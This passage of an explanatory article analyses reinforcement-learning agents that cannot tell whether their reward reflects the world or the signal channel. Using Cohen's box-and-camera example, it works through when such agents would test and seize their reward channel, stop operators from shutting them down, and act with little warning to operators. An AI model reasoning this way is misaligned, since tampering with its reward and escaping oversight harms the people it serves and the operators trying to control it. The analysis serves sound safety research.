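# How approximate inference changes an agent's handling of rival explanations of its reward

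## Two explanations of reward that fit the same data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score, the reward. After each action, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and a reward. At first it does not know how its actions affect its rewards, so it has to find out by acting. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* traces this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to successive patients so as to cure the most. Each choice of treatment was an action, and each cured patient was a reward.

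Thompson's reward was the cure itself. An artificial agent receives its reward through something like a sensor, a cable, or a person at a keyboard, so the reward could depend either on the fact being reported or on the report. The two agree in normal operation, so past experience fits both explanations. An idealized agent that reasons with probabilities would keep both explanations open and might run an experiment to find out which is true. If the reward turned out to depend on the report, the agent would do best to take control of the report. Real systems can only approximate this reasoning. Approximations differ in how they treat two explanations that fit the data equally well, so they may make an agent more or less inclined to experiment on its reward or to seize it.

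### World-models and Bayes' rule

A world-model is a hypothesis about how the agent's surroundings respond to it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines it as a function that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, plus the next action, and returns a probability for every possible next observation and reward. A world-model only has to make these predictions, and need not contain a picture of the world that a person would recognize.

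A Bayesian agent starts with a set of world-models and gives each one, written ν, a prior weight w(ν), which is its probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then fixes the weight of each world-model before step t:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here h with the subscript <t is the history before step t, and a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step k. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. A world-model keeps its weight if it gave high probability to what happened.

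Two world-models can be compared by dividing one's weight by the other's. The rescaling cancels, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by one factor for each step. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability that one model gave to what happened divided by the probability that its rival gave. If one model gives probability 1 to everything that happens and its rival gives probability 1/2, ten steps multiply the odds by 1,024.

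An exact Bayesian agent keeps the whole posterior, predicts with the weighted average of all its world-models, and accounts for future learning when it plans. The best-known design is Hutter's AIXI, whose world-models include every computable hypothesis. Nobody can run such an agent. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) concede that their own variant of AIXI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many other candidate worlds.

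### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent has an incentive to interfere with the delivery of its own reward. They illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Michael Cohen, the lead author, retells in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

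Suppose that somebody owns a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right. Cohen makes it magic to set aside a separate problem, that any real report on the state of the world might be flawed. The owner wants an AI agent to improve the world, so the agent should learn which actions raise the number. To get the number to the agent, the owner points a camera at the box, runs a character-recognition program on the image, and passes the result to the agent as its reward.

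The interviewers asked why the owner could not simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he had seen no convincing way to turn that instruction into a program that chooses actions to carry it out, though he did not call it impossible. Replacing the box with economic statistics sent over the internet would make no difference, because some physical system, which the camera represents, would still have to carry the numbers.

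After some time the agent has a long record of rewards, and two hypotheses account for it equally well.

- On the world-state hypothesis, reward equals some fact about the world, in this case the number that the box displays. Cohen calls this the "distal" model, because the box lies far from the agent's own computation.
- On the signal hypothesis, reward equals what the delivery channel carries, in this case the number that the camera sees. Cohen calls this the "proximal" model.

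The terms come from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about how a mental state can be about a distant object when only sensory stimulation reaches the mind. The signal hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, since reward might equal the number on the wire behind the character-recognition program or the value in a particular memory cell. For most purposes, the camera version can stand for all of them.

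The agent's best course of action is very different under the two hypotheses. If the world-state hypothesis is true, the agent earns reward by improving the world, because the box is stipulated to track how good the world is. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can earn reward just as well by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Holding up a card once to see what reward follows is called testing, or probing. Taking lasting control of the channel so that it always delivers high reward is called seizing. Cohen expects seizing to be drastic if it happens at all, because people would soon switch off an agent that merely blocked its camera, so a plan for long-term reward would also have to stop them.

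### Why more data does not settle the matter

In ordinary operation, the number the camera reads is the number the box displays. Two world-models that differ only in which of these numbers sets the reward therefore give the same probability to every reward in the record. The likelihood ratio is 1 at every step, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however long the record is.

Suppose the agent initially considers the world-state hypothesis three times as probable as the signal hypothesis. After a million readings, the odds are still 3 to 1. Then a card displaying 0.9 slips in front of the lens while the box displays 0.4, and the agent receives a reward of 0.9. The signal hypothesis predicted exactly this. If the world-state hypothesis gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance, say because of an equipment fault, this one observation changes the odds to 1,000 to 3 in favour of the signal hypothesis.

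Evidence can count against the world-state hypothesis or be neutral, but no card can favour it over the signal hypothesis. Every reward the agent receives comes through the channel and therefore equals what the channel delivers. A misreading by the character-recognition program could refute the version of the signal hypothesis that refers to the camera, but only in favour of a version that refers to a later point in the channel. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne accordingly write that no observation can refute the conclusion that the sending of the reward was itself what mattered.

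An accident, such as a smudge on the lens that turns a 3 into an 8, provides the same evidence as a deliberate test, and Cohen limits his claim to a past in which nothing like this has happened. One of the interviewers proposed covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen answered that this message must also reach the agent through a signal, perhaps from a button that the operator presses. The signal hypothesis would then still fit the data if amended so that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. The amendment makes the hypothesis a little more complex, and Cohen thought it worth studying whether many such amendments could give an agent a strong enough bias against it. That bias would come from the prior, since the likelihood ratio would remain 1.

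Statisticians call this problem partial identification. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes an "identified set", the range of values that fit the data equally well. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the Bayesian form, which divides the unknowns into a part that the data inform and a part that they do not. Once the informed part is fixed, the posterior for the other part equals its prior, whatever the dataset.

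The same work adds a qualification that matters for the box and the camera. When the possible values of the uninformed part depend on the informed part, learning about the informed part indirectly changes beliefs about the uninformed part. An agent that discovers cameras in its surroundings will discard world-models without cameras, many of which may have tied reward directly to the world. The odds between whole families of world-models can therefore change during ordinary operation, although the odds between two matched members stay fixed. The starting odds depend on the prior, which usually favours the hypothesis that is simpler to specify.

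Approximation errors normally matter less as data accumulate, but here they may not. Cohen and Hutter prove a version of the normal case in which the true environment has some prior weight. The most probable world-models that together cover a fixed share of the posterior then all come to make the same predictions as the true model, so an agent could discard the rest of its posterior and still predict well in the end. But for actions, the result covers only the courses of action that the agent actually follows, or follows with some steady probability. An agent that never covers its camera gets no guarantee about what would happen if it did, and both hypotheses can satisfy the theorem indefinitely. Until something makes the box and the camera differ, the prior and the approximation together determine what the agent believes about its reward.

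### The delusion box and the later argument

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations, including reward, before they reach it. The environment's output passes through the box, and the agent writes the program that the box runs. At first the program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement-learning agent will reprogram the box to return a constant reward of 1 once it considers the box likely enough to exist. Let P be that probability and r the average reward the agent expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P, and leaving it alone is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), so the agent switches at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). With r at 0.5 the threshold is two-thirds, and with r at 0.9 it is about 0.91. Bill Hibbard, in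 *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), points out that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" with supporting "arguments".

Their agent is uncertain only about whether a delusion box exists. Its goal is by definition the reward signal that it receives, so it never entertains the world-state hypothesis. The agent in the later argument has to infer what determines its reward, and Cohen told Hear This Idea that earlier arguments about AI risk had missed the viability of both explanations. To get from that uncertainty to an actual test takes four assumptions, whose wording Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

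1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. Such an agent probably has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis and in favour of the world-state hypothesis.
4. Experiments that would separate the two hypotheses cost little, according to both hypotheses.

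Two further assumptions concern whether an agent could gain enough power to seize its reward and would beat the humans who tried to stop it. Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses by arguing that an agent could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming ideas about the source of a patient's depression. He has a stronger argument from unfamiliar video games, because a player can master one only by working out what earns points. On bias, he allows that an agent confined to chess might never take the signal hypothesis seriously, but he compares dismissing reasonable hypotheses without evidence to dogmatism, which tends to damage competence in general. He also notes that an agent must give up a lot to experiment only if every possible way of running the experiment requires it, and that operators are unlikely to close off every way that doesn't. Whether a test is worthwhile also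 depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

Cohen is least confident in the assumption about rational planning. Among very advanced agents whose builders make no effort to avoid the assumptions, he gives a 10 percent chance that the assumption about hypotheses fails for at least one agent in twenty, and a 40 percent chance that the assumption about rational planning fails for at least two in five. He describes these figures, which are his own judgement and not based on measurement, as biased towards optimism. He has a concrete reason to doubt the assumption about rational planning. He has designed a cautious planner, an agent that chooses by the worst case among its plausible world-models, and the assumption fails for it. Approximate inference can also affect this assumption by changing what an agent expects to gain by learning, and it can affect the assumption about bias by removing a hypothesis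 that the prior took seriously.

### Four ways to approximate a posterior

When the world-model is a neural network, each setting of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) is a separate hypothesis, and the posterior is a distribution over all possible settings. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats both this posterior and the predictions that follow from it as intractable, meaning that it isn't practical to calculate them exactly, so researchers use a simpler distribution in place of the posterior.

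An agent that uses a point estimate keeps a single hypothesis, usually the most probable one, and plans as if it were true. For a neural network, this means keeping one setting of the weights, and the most probable setting is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's agent picks a most probable world-model at the start of each episode and maximizes expected reward within it.

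A variational approximation replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. If the family contains all Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, for example, the method adjusts the mean and the spread. The usual criterion of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another (*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, 2025).

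An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. The system averages their predictions and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Mathematically, an ensemble is a posterior with all its weight on a handful of points, one for each network.

In amortized inference, a network learns from many training examples to output beliefs directly, instead of computing Bayes' rule afresh for each new body of data. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites the variational autoencoder, a generative model from 2014, as a prominent case. In an agent, a network with memory can do this by reading the history of actions, observations and rewards, after which its internal state serves as the posterior.

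## When an exact Bayesian agent works, tests or seizes

The exact Bayesian agent is the baseline for seeing what an approximation changes. In the box-and-camera problem, it can continue honest work, test the hypotheses, or seize the reward channel without testing. Honest work here means whatever earns reward under both hypotheses. The agent's choice depends on the probability it assigns to the signal hypothesis and on the value of information, which is the expected reward an agent gains by learning something before it chooses.

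### Why free information never lowers expected reward

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer published a puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor could work out the probability that Eclipse will win from one fact, such as the champion jockey riding it, or from that fact and many others. Anyone would rather bet using the better-informed probability. Ayer argued that the view he was attacking, that each probability is simply correct relative to its own evidence, could not explain this preference. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a short proof about rational choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes an earlier one in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and never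 published.

Good's agent can either choose an act now or first make an observation that costs nothing. Write P(H_i) for the probability of hypothesis i, P(E_k | H_i) for the probability of result k if that hypothesis is true, and u_ij for the payoff of act j under it. The value of observing first is on the left, and the value of choosing now is on the right:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

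The only difference is the order of the first two operations. An agent that observes first picks the best act separately for each result, while an agent that chooses now must pick one act for all of them. The observer can always pick the act it would have chosen without observing, so it cannot expect to do worse. It expects to do better unless a single act is best after every result. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, starting from the observation that if learning the true value of an action would not change the agent's policy, it would not change the agent's future rewards either.

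The proof depends on conditions that Skyrms sets out. The test must leave the world and the available acts unchanged. In his counterexample, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello tests a match by lighting it, so it can't be used later. The agent must also know that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Skyrms gives the examples of a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who reads the result correctly and then picks the worst act. An agent that only approximates Bayes' rule may break the updating condition in a milder way, so Good's guarantee does not automatically cover it. The theorem also does not hold in general for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows, and this matters for some cautious planners.

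### A worked example

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left. Honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step under both hypotheses. Seizing yields 1 per step if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if the world-state hypothesis is true, and the agent cannot undo it. A test takes 10 steps, yields no reward, and shows which hypothesis is true. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the signal hypothesis.

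- Working throughout is worth 0.6 × 1,000 = 600.
- Seizing at once is worth 1,000p.
- Testing first leaves 990 steps. With probability p the agent learns that the signal hypothesis is true, seizes, and earns 990. Otherwise it works and earns 594. The expected total is 990p + 594(1 − p), or 594 + 396p.

Testing beats working when 396p is more than 6, which means p is above about 1.5 percent. It beats seizing at once when 604p is less than 594, which means p is below about 98.3 percent. The exact Bayesian agent therefore tests across nearly the whole range of possible beliefs.

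An agent that considers the world-state hypothesis three times as probable as the signal hypothesis puts p, the probability of the signal hypothesis, at 25 percent. Working is worth 600 to it, seizing 250, and testing 693. The test costs it 6 in lost wages and offers a one-in-four chance of earning 990 instead of 594. If a card then accidentally slips in front of the lens and moves the odds to 1,000 to 3 in favour of the signal hypothesis, p rises to 99.7 percent. The agent then seizes without testing, because it is already nearly certain what a test would show.

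If the test were free, it would raise the agent's expected reward by 400p when p is below 60 percent and by 600(1 − p) when p is above it. The gain peaks at 240 when p is 60 percent, where working and seizing look equally good. At 50 percent, where the agent is most uncertain about which hypothesis is true, the gain is 200.

### Costly tests, unreliable tests and seizures that can be undone

A test that takes c steps is worth (1,000 − c)(0.6 + 0.4p). As c grows, the range of beliefs at which the agent tests narrows towards 60 percent.

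| Steps the test takes | The agent tests when p lies between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% and 100% |
| 10 | 1.5% and 98.3% |
| 100 | 16.7% and 84.4% |
| 200 | 37.5% and 70.6% |
| 286 or more | never |

Besides losing time to the test, the agent runs the risk that the operators might notice it and switch the agent off for good. At p = 25 percent, the ten-step test still beats honest work as long as this risk is below about 13 percent. Wheeler argues that apparent exceptions to Good's principle all involve a hidden downside to learning, and that once this downside is explicit, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between it and a better choice.

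Real tests may also give the wrong answer. Suppose the ten-step test is right nine times in ten, whichever hypothesis is true. If an agent starts with p at 25 percent, a result favouring the signal hypothesis raises p to 75 percent and the agent seizes. After the opposite result, it works. Testing is then worth about 639, less than the 693 of a perfect test but more than the 600 from working. If the test is right only eight times in ten, a result favouring the signal hypothesis raises p to 57 percent, which is too low to make seizing worthwhile. The agent would work whatever the result, so the test would waste ten steps.

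Suppose instead that the agent can undo a seizure without penalty and that one step is enough to show whether seizing brings reward. Seizing then also serves as a test, and it is worth 1,000p + 599.4(1 − p), because an agent that finds no reward goes back to work with 999 steps left. This is more than the separate ten-step test is worth at every p, and more than working is worth when p is above about 0.15 percent. An agent with p at 1 percent would therefore keep working if seizing were permanent but seize if it were reversible. Cohen's scenario is closer to the permanent case, because he expects the operators to shut down an agent that makes a visible and incomplete attempt.

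### Why the test favours the signal hypothesis

An agent with p at 25 percent expects a one-in-four chance that a perfect test will raise p to 100 percent and a three-in-four chance that it will lower p to zero. The average of these outcomes is 25 percent. For any Bayesian agent and any test, the average expected probability after the test equals the probability before it. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* concludes that such an agent cannot devise a plan that it expects, on average, to raise its confidence in a theory. The agent therefore expects the test, on average, to favour neither hypothesis.

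Someone who knows how the agent is built can predict the result of a card test. Every reward arrives through the channel, so the result will match the signal hypothesis whatever the agent believed beforehand. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that one should call both hypotheses equally correct only as long as the agent never interrupts the channel.

In the example, an agent with p at 25 percent tests because it sees a 25 percent chance of a large gain, but it expects to go back to work afterward. An operator who understands the camera should expect the test to end in a seizure almost every time, so the important threshold for the operator is the 1.5 percent at which the agent starts testing. An agent that could foresee the result would already have p near 100 percent and would seize without testing.

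### A planner that averages but does not plan to learn

An agent can keep the whole posterior and still never test. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines the mean reward of an action under a belief b as the average over hypotheses θ, each weighted by its probability:

$$R_b(s,a) = \int_\theta R_\theta(s,a)\,b(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here s is the current state and a is the action. In the example, the mean reward is 0.6 for a step of work and p for a step of seizing. A planner that computes these averages correctly, but plans as if its beliefs will never change, works when p is below 0.6 and seizes when p is above it. By its calculation, a test is a pure loss, because it uses up ten steps without changing what the planner does afterwards. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, makes the general point that a method that does not explicitly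 account for posterior uncertainty when selecting actions cannot deliberately choose one whose only benefit is information.

The exact Bayesian agent plans over pairs of a physical state and a belief. For each possible observation, it works out how its belief would change and what it would do then. In AIXI, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls a good theoretical model for an agent that stands apart from its environment, each action is a function of everything that has happened so far. A plan is therefore a set of responses to possible events, such as "seize if the reward follows the card, otherwise work". Because the plan can depend on the test's result, the agent's calculation includes the value of the test.

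The two planners behave as follows, assuming that a test comes out as the operators would expect.

| Weight on the signal hypothesis (p) | Planner that averages and ignores learning | Exact Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | works | works |
| 1.5% to 60% | works | tests, then seizes |
| 60% to 98.3% | seizes at once | tests, then seizes |
| Above 98.3% | seizes at once | seizes at once |

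The less capable planner is safer over a wide range of moderate beliefs, but it is not safe in general. It still updates on whatever it sees, so an accident such as the slipped card could raise its belief past 60 percent. Between 60 and 98.3 percent, it seizes without checking. If the world-state hypothesis were somehow true, this planner would lose everything, whereas the exact agent would find out in time and go back to work.

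Planning to learn takes so much computation that designers often leave it out. The set of possible beliefs is very large or infinite, and an agent that keeps learning may never hold the same belief twice. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), exact planning of this kind is computationally intractable even when the environment has only a few states. A common shortcut is to sample hypotheses from the posterior and plan without looking ahead to further learning.

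The survey describes a design that falls between the two planners, a 1999 method by Dearden and colleagues that scores each action by its expected reward plus an estimate of the value of what it would reveal. The estimate looks only one step ahead, and the survey warns that this can give a very limited view of what an action might reveal. An agent using this method might never get as far as holding a card up to the camera, because fetching the card and carrying it to the lens reveal nothing.

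### Would advanced agents plan this way?

Cohen's assumption about rational planning amounts to the claim that sufficiently advanced agents will resemble the exact Bayesian agent in this respect. His main defence, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, is that it is hard to act extremely competently in the world without being rational about which facts to try to learn. He told Hear This Idea that developers could design this behaviour explicitly or "stumble through policy space" until they found it.

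Nayebi (2026) gives some formal support to part of this. He proves that an agent with low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks, meaning that it scores close to the best possible on average, must have a structured internal state that predicts the results of its actions. The proof does not assume that the agent is optimal or that anyone gave it a model of its environment. But the theorem covers what a competent agent must be able to predict, not whether it would give up ten steps of reward to predict better, as the assumption about rational planning requires.

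Cohen says the assumption also fails for the quantilizer, as it does for his own cautious planner. A quantilizer picks at random from the better options that a human might plausibly have chosen, instead of looking for the single best one. He worries that quantilizers may not become very capable. But developers already use a similar method for other reasons when they penalize a system for straying too far from imitating people. The assumption might therefore fail by accident for some advanced agents, although he expects the method to lose its appeal once reinforcement learning surpasses human performance in general.

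He puts the chance that the assumption fails in at least two in five very advanced agents at 40 percent, a deliberately optimistic estimate. He lowers it to 10 percent for at least four in five agents and 5 percent for at least nine in ten.

The remaining assumption in this part of the argument is that a test sacrifices little reward under either hypothesis. A permanent seizure would also settle the question, but the agent would lose nothing if the signal hypothesis is true and everything if the world-state hypothesis is true, so an uncertain agent has reason to look for a gentler test. The ten steps without reward in the example may overstate what a gentler test would sacrifice. An agent that briefly holds up a card displaying a 1 would earn 1 a step under the signal hypothesis, and under the world-state hypothesis it would still earn whatever the box displayed.

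Cohen's view that operators could hardly block every easy experiment is most convincing for agents with many possible actions. To run a test, a chess program would have to send a message to the people watching through its choice of pawn moves, which he concedes would be tricky. Short horizons also weaken the assumption. In the example, a ten-step test is never worthwhile for an agent that plans 35 steps ahead or fewer. He gives a 30 percent chance that tests are not worthwhile for at least three in ten very advanced agents, 10 percent for seven in ten, and 3 percent for nine in ten. These figures are again deliberately optimistic.

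In an appendix to the essay, Cohen considers an agent that cannot run a test because it has stopped seeing its rewards and knows it. It would do best to maximize its average reward under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If it were capable enough, it could do well under both by placing a 1 in front of the camera, using vast resources to guard it, and using other vast resources to raise the number on the box. Neither hypothesis would dominate the average, because reward never goes above 1. In the worked example the agent has to choose between working and seizing, so without a test it would seize only above 60 percent, the same threshold as for the planner that ignores learning.

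## Planning with the single most probable world-model

An exact Bayesian agent tests because it does not know which explanation of its reward is true. A point-estimate planner, the cheapest approximation to such an agent, repeats four steps:

1. It finds the world-model with the highest posterior probability, given everything it has observed.
2. It raises that probability to 1 and drops every other world-model from the calculation.
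3. It works out how much reward each available plan would earn if the chosen world-model were true.
4. It carries out the best plan until new data or a fixed schedule sends it back to step 1.

Planning with only the most probable world-model removes any reason to test rival explanations. In Good's proof, an agent gains by observing first because it can choose a different act after each result. With only one hypothesis left, no result changes the payoff the agent expects from each act, so the same act is best whatever it observes. A test that gives up no reward is then worth nothing, and one that gives up reward is a loss.

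In the example with 1,000 steps, a planner that has settled on the world-state hypothesis expects 600 from working, 594 from testing and then working, and 0 from seizing. A planner that has settled on the signal hypothesis expects 1,000 from seizing, 990 from testing and then seizing, and 600 from working. Testing is second best in both cases, so the exact agent tests only because it is unsure which hypothesis is true. The point-estimate planner works without testing when p, again the probability of the signal hypothesis, is below 50 percent, and seizes without testing when p is above 50 percent. The exact agent would still test first at any p between 50 and 98.3 percent.

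The point-estimate planner's 50 percent threshold does not depend on the size of the rewards. If honest work gave a reward of 0.9 per step, a planner that averages over its hypotheses but ignores learning would seize only when p passed 90 percent. If work gave 0.3, it would seize from 30 percent. The point-estimate planner can therefore seize at a lower or higher probability than the averaging planner. The table gives each planner's choice in the original example and the expected reward of that choice under the full posterior.

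| p | Point-estimate planner | Planner that averages and ignores learning | Exact Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | works, 600 | works, 600 | tests, 614 |
| 25% | works, 600 | works, 600 | tests, 693 |
| 55% | seizes, 550 | works, 600 | tests, 812 |
| 84% | seizes, 840 | seizes, 840 | tests, 927 |

If the most probable world-model has a posterior probability of 55 percent, the point-estimate planner expects 1,000 from a plan that is worth 550 under its own posterior. This analysis assumes that each world-model attributes reward to only one source. A single world-model that conditions on the whole history could behave like a mixture of the two explanations, and a planner using it would value a test to distinguish them.

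### Certainty equivalence and dual control

Control theorists have studied this shortcut since the 1960s. A controller chooses inputs, such as the current sent to a motor, to keep a system near a target, often without knowing exactly how the system responds. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, define certainty equivalence as replacing the unknown quantity with its current estimate and acting as if the estimate were correct. They call it the simplest and most widely used policy for control under partial observation. The estimate is usually the mean of the controller's beliefs, which is also the most probable value when those beliefs are bell-shaped. Two rival explanations of reward have no midpoint, so a planner that uses a single explanation has to pick one of them.

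The alternative to planning with a single model is "dual control", a term the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum coined in 1960–61. A dual controller takes into account that an input both steers the system and produces data about how the system responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, identify Feldbaum's idea with what machine learning now calls Bayesian reinforcement learning. They write that certainty-equivalent controllers do not explore, so all their learning is passive.

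Their simplest example has a state x that the controller wants to bring to zero. The next state is ax + bu plus noise, where u is the input and b is unknown. The controller's belief about b has mean μ and variance σ², and U is the cost of using large inputs. Klenske and Hennig compare the certainty-equivalent input with a "cautious" one, which minimizes the expected cost of the next step over the whole belief:

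$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2} \qquad\qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U+\sigma^2+\mu^2}$$

Suppose that x is 10 and that a, μ, U and the noise variance are all 1. The certainty-equivalent input is −5 however uncertain the controller is about b. The cautious input is −1 when σ² is 8 and only −0.01 when σ² is 998. An input of −0.01 reduces the variance only from 998 to about 907. A very uncertain cautious controller hardly acts, so it hardly learns, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon. The certainty-equivalent input would cut the same variance to about 0.04 in one step, although the controller does not choose it in order to learn.

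The certainty-equivalent controller corresponds to the point-estimate planner, and the cautious controller to the planner that averages and ignores learning. The exact Bayesian agent is a dual controller. In the motor example, b affects every response to an input, so a passive learner soon learns what it needs to know. In the box-and-camera problem, however, ordinary work produces no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so a passive learner can work forever without reducing its uncertainty.

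Certainty equivalence is optimal in some problems. The classic case has linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise and known parameters, so only the state is uncertain. The controller's inputs then change the state but not how accurately the controller can estimate it. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when inputs don't affect the accuracy of the estimate. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a flaw that Derpich and Yüksel later found in half of the proof. Certainty equivalence can be optimal even when inputs do affect the accuracy of the estimate.

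Wang and colleagues study this gap in a model with one unknown, θ, and an observation y = θu + e, where e is noise. If the controller's variance for θ is P, then after input u it is

$$P' = \frac{P}{1+Pu^2}$$

With u = 0, the controller sees only noise, so the variance stays at P. An agent that never interferes with its camera is in a similar position. Wang and colleagues show that certainty equivalence can still be best for a single decision in this model if the expected future cost doesn't depend on the input. The box-and-camera problem violates that condition because a test raises the agent's expected future reward.

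In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives a policy that is optimal against worst-case disturbances and model parameters. The policy probes the system by adding random variation to its inputs until it has enough data, then becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller. An agent that follows the box and the camera in normal operation never gets enough data about where its reward comes from to reach the second stage.

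### A smudge on the lens

A point-estimate planner that has settled on the world-state hypothesis does the intended task and never tests that hypothesis against the signal hypothesis. The danger remains if the planner selects its most probable world-model again when new data arrive, because it can then switch to the signal hypothesis.

Suppose that p is 5 percent, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the world-state hypothesis. Before the agent acts, a smudge on the lens makes the camera misread the number on the box, and the reward follows the camera. If this event is 100 times more likely under the signal hypothesis, the odds become 100 to 19 in its favour, and p rises to 84 percent. The point-estimate planner now drops the world-state hypothesis and seizes the channel at once. The exact agent would still test first, because it would lose everything by seizing the channel in the 16 percent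 of cases in which the world-state hypothesis is true.

The planner switches to the signal hypothesis when the likelihood ratio favoring it exceeds the prior odds against it. If its prior probability p is 5 percent, the ratio must exceed 19, and if p is 1 percent, it must exceed 99. If p starts at one in 10,000, a smudge with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises it only to about 1 percent. Accidents of this kind never lower the odds, and a second such smudge brings them to 10,000 to 9,999 in favor of the signal hypothesis, so the planner seizes control of the signal.

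This calculation treats the world-state hypothesis as fixed. A patched version, in which reward equals the number on the box except when the lens is dirty, would also predict the smudge. Its prior weight would be lower because it is more complicated, but the smudge would not count against it. If it became the most probable hypothesis, the planner would keep working. An agent with many such patches might explain many accidents this way, so the 84 percent figure is an upper estimate for an agent with rich enough hypotheses.

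Even so, the point estimate greatly changes how often the agent seizes. At p = 5 percent, the exact agent tests without waiting for an accident, and because the reward follows the card, it then seizes. The point-estimate planner seizes only if a smudge occurs. About 10 percent of 1,000-step runs contain at least one smudge if the chance per step is one in 10,000, and about 63 percent do if it is one in 1,000. But the point-estimate planner gives the operators less warning. The exact agent's test takes ten steps, during which somebody might notice a card in front of the camera. The point-estimate planner goes straight from honest work to seizure, with nothing in its record to suggest the change.

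### Boxed Myopic AI

Before the box-and-camera example, Cohen helped design an agent that deliberately plans with its most probable world-model. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter described this agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and published a fuller version in 2021. This theoretical design is meant to show that a highly capable reward-maximizer need not seek power over the outside world.

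The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Time is divided into episodes, and the agent cares only about reward in the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for any remaining steps is 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The agent therefore cannot affect the outside world until its rewards for that episode are fixed.

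Since the agent plans each episode within a single world-model, it sees no value in learning, and the design handles exploration separately. In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses all the actions while the agent observes the results. The probability of such an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where η is a constant and IG is the expected information gain. This is the amount by which the agent expects the mentor's episode to change its posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and covering both the world-models and the possible policies of the mentor. The agent thus keeps its full posterior for deciding when to ask for help and uses only the top world-model to decide what to do when it acts alone. A human chooses the experiments, which avoids the danger that the agent might choose a harmful one.

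Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent calls on the mentor less and less often. Their limited-exploration theorem puts a finite bound on the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_{\text{exp},i}^{\,2} \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)} \;<\;\infty$$

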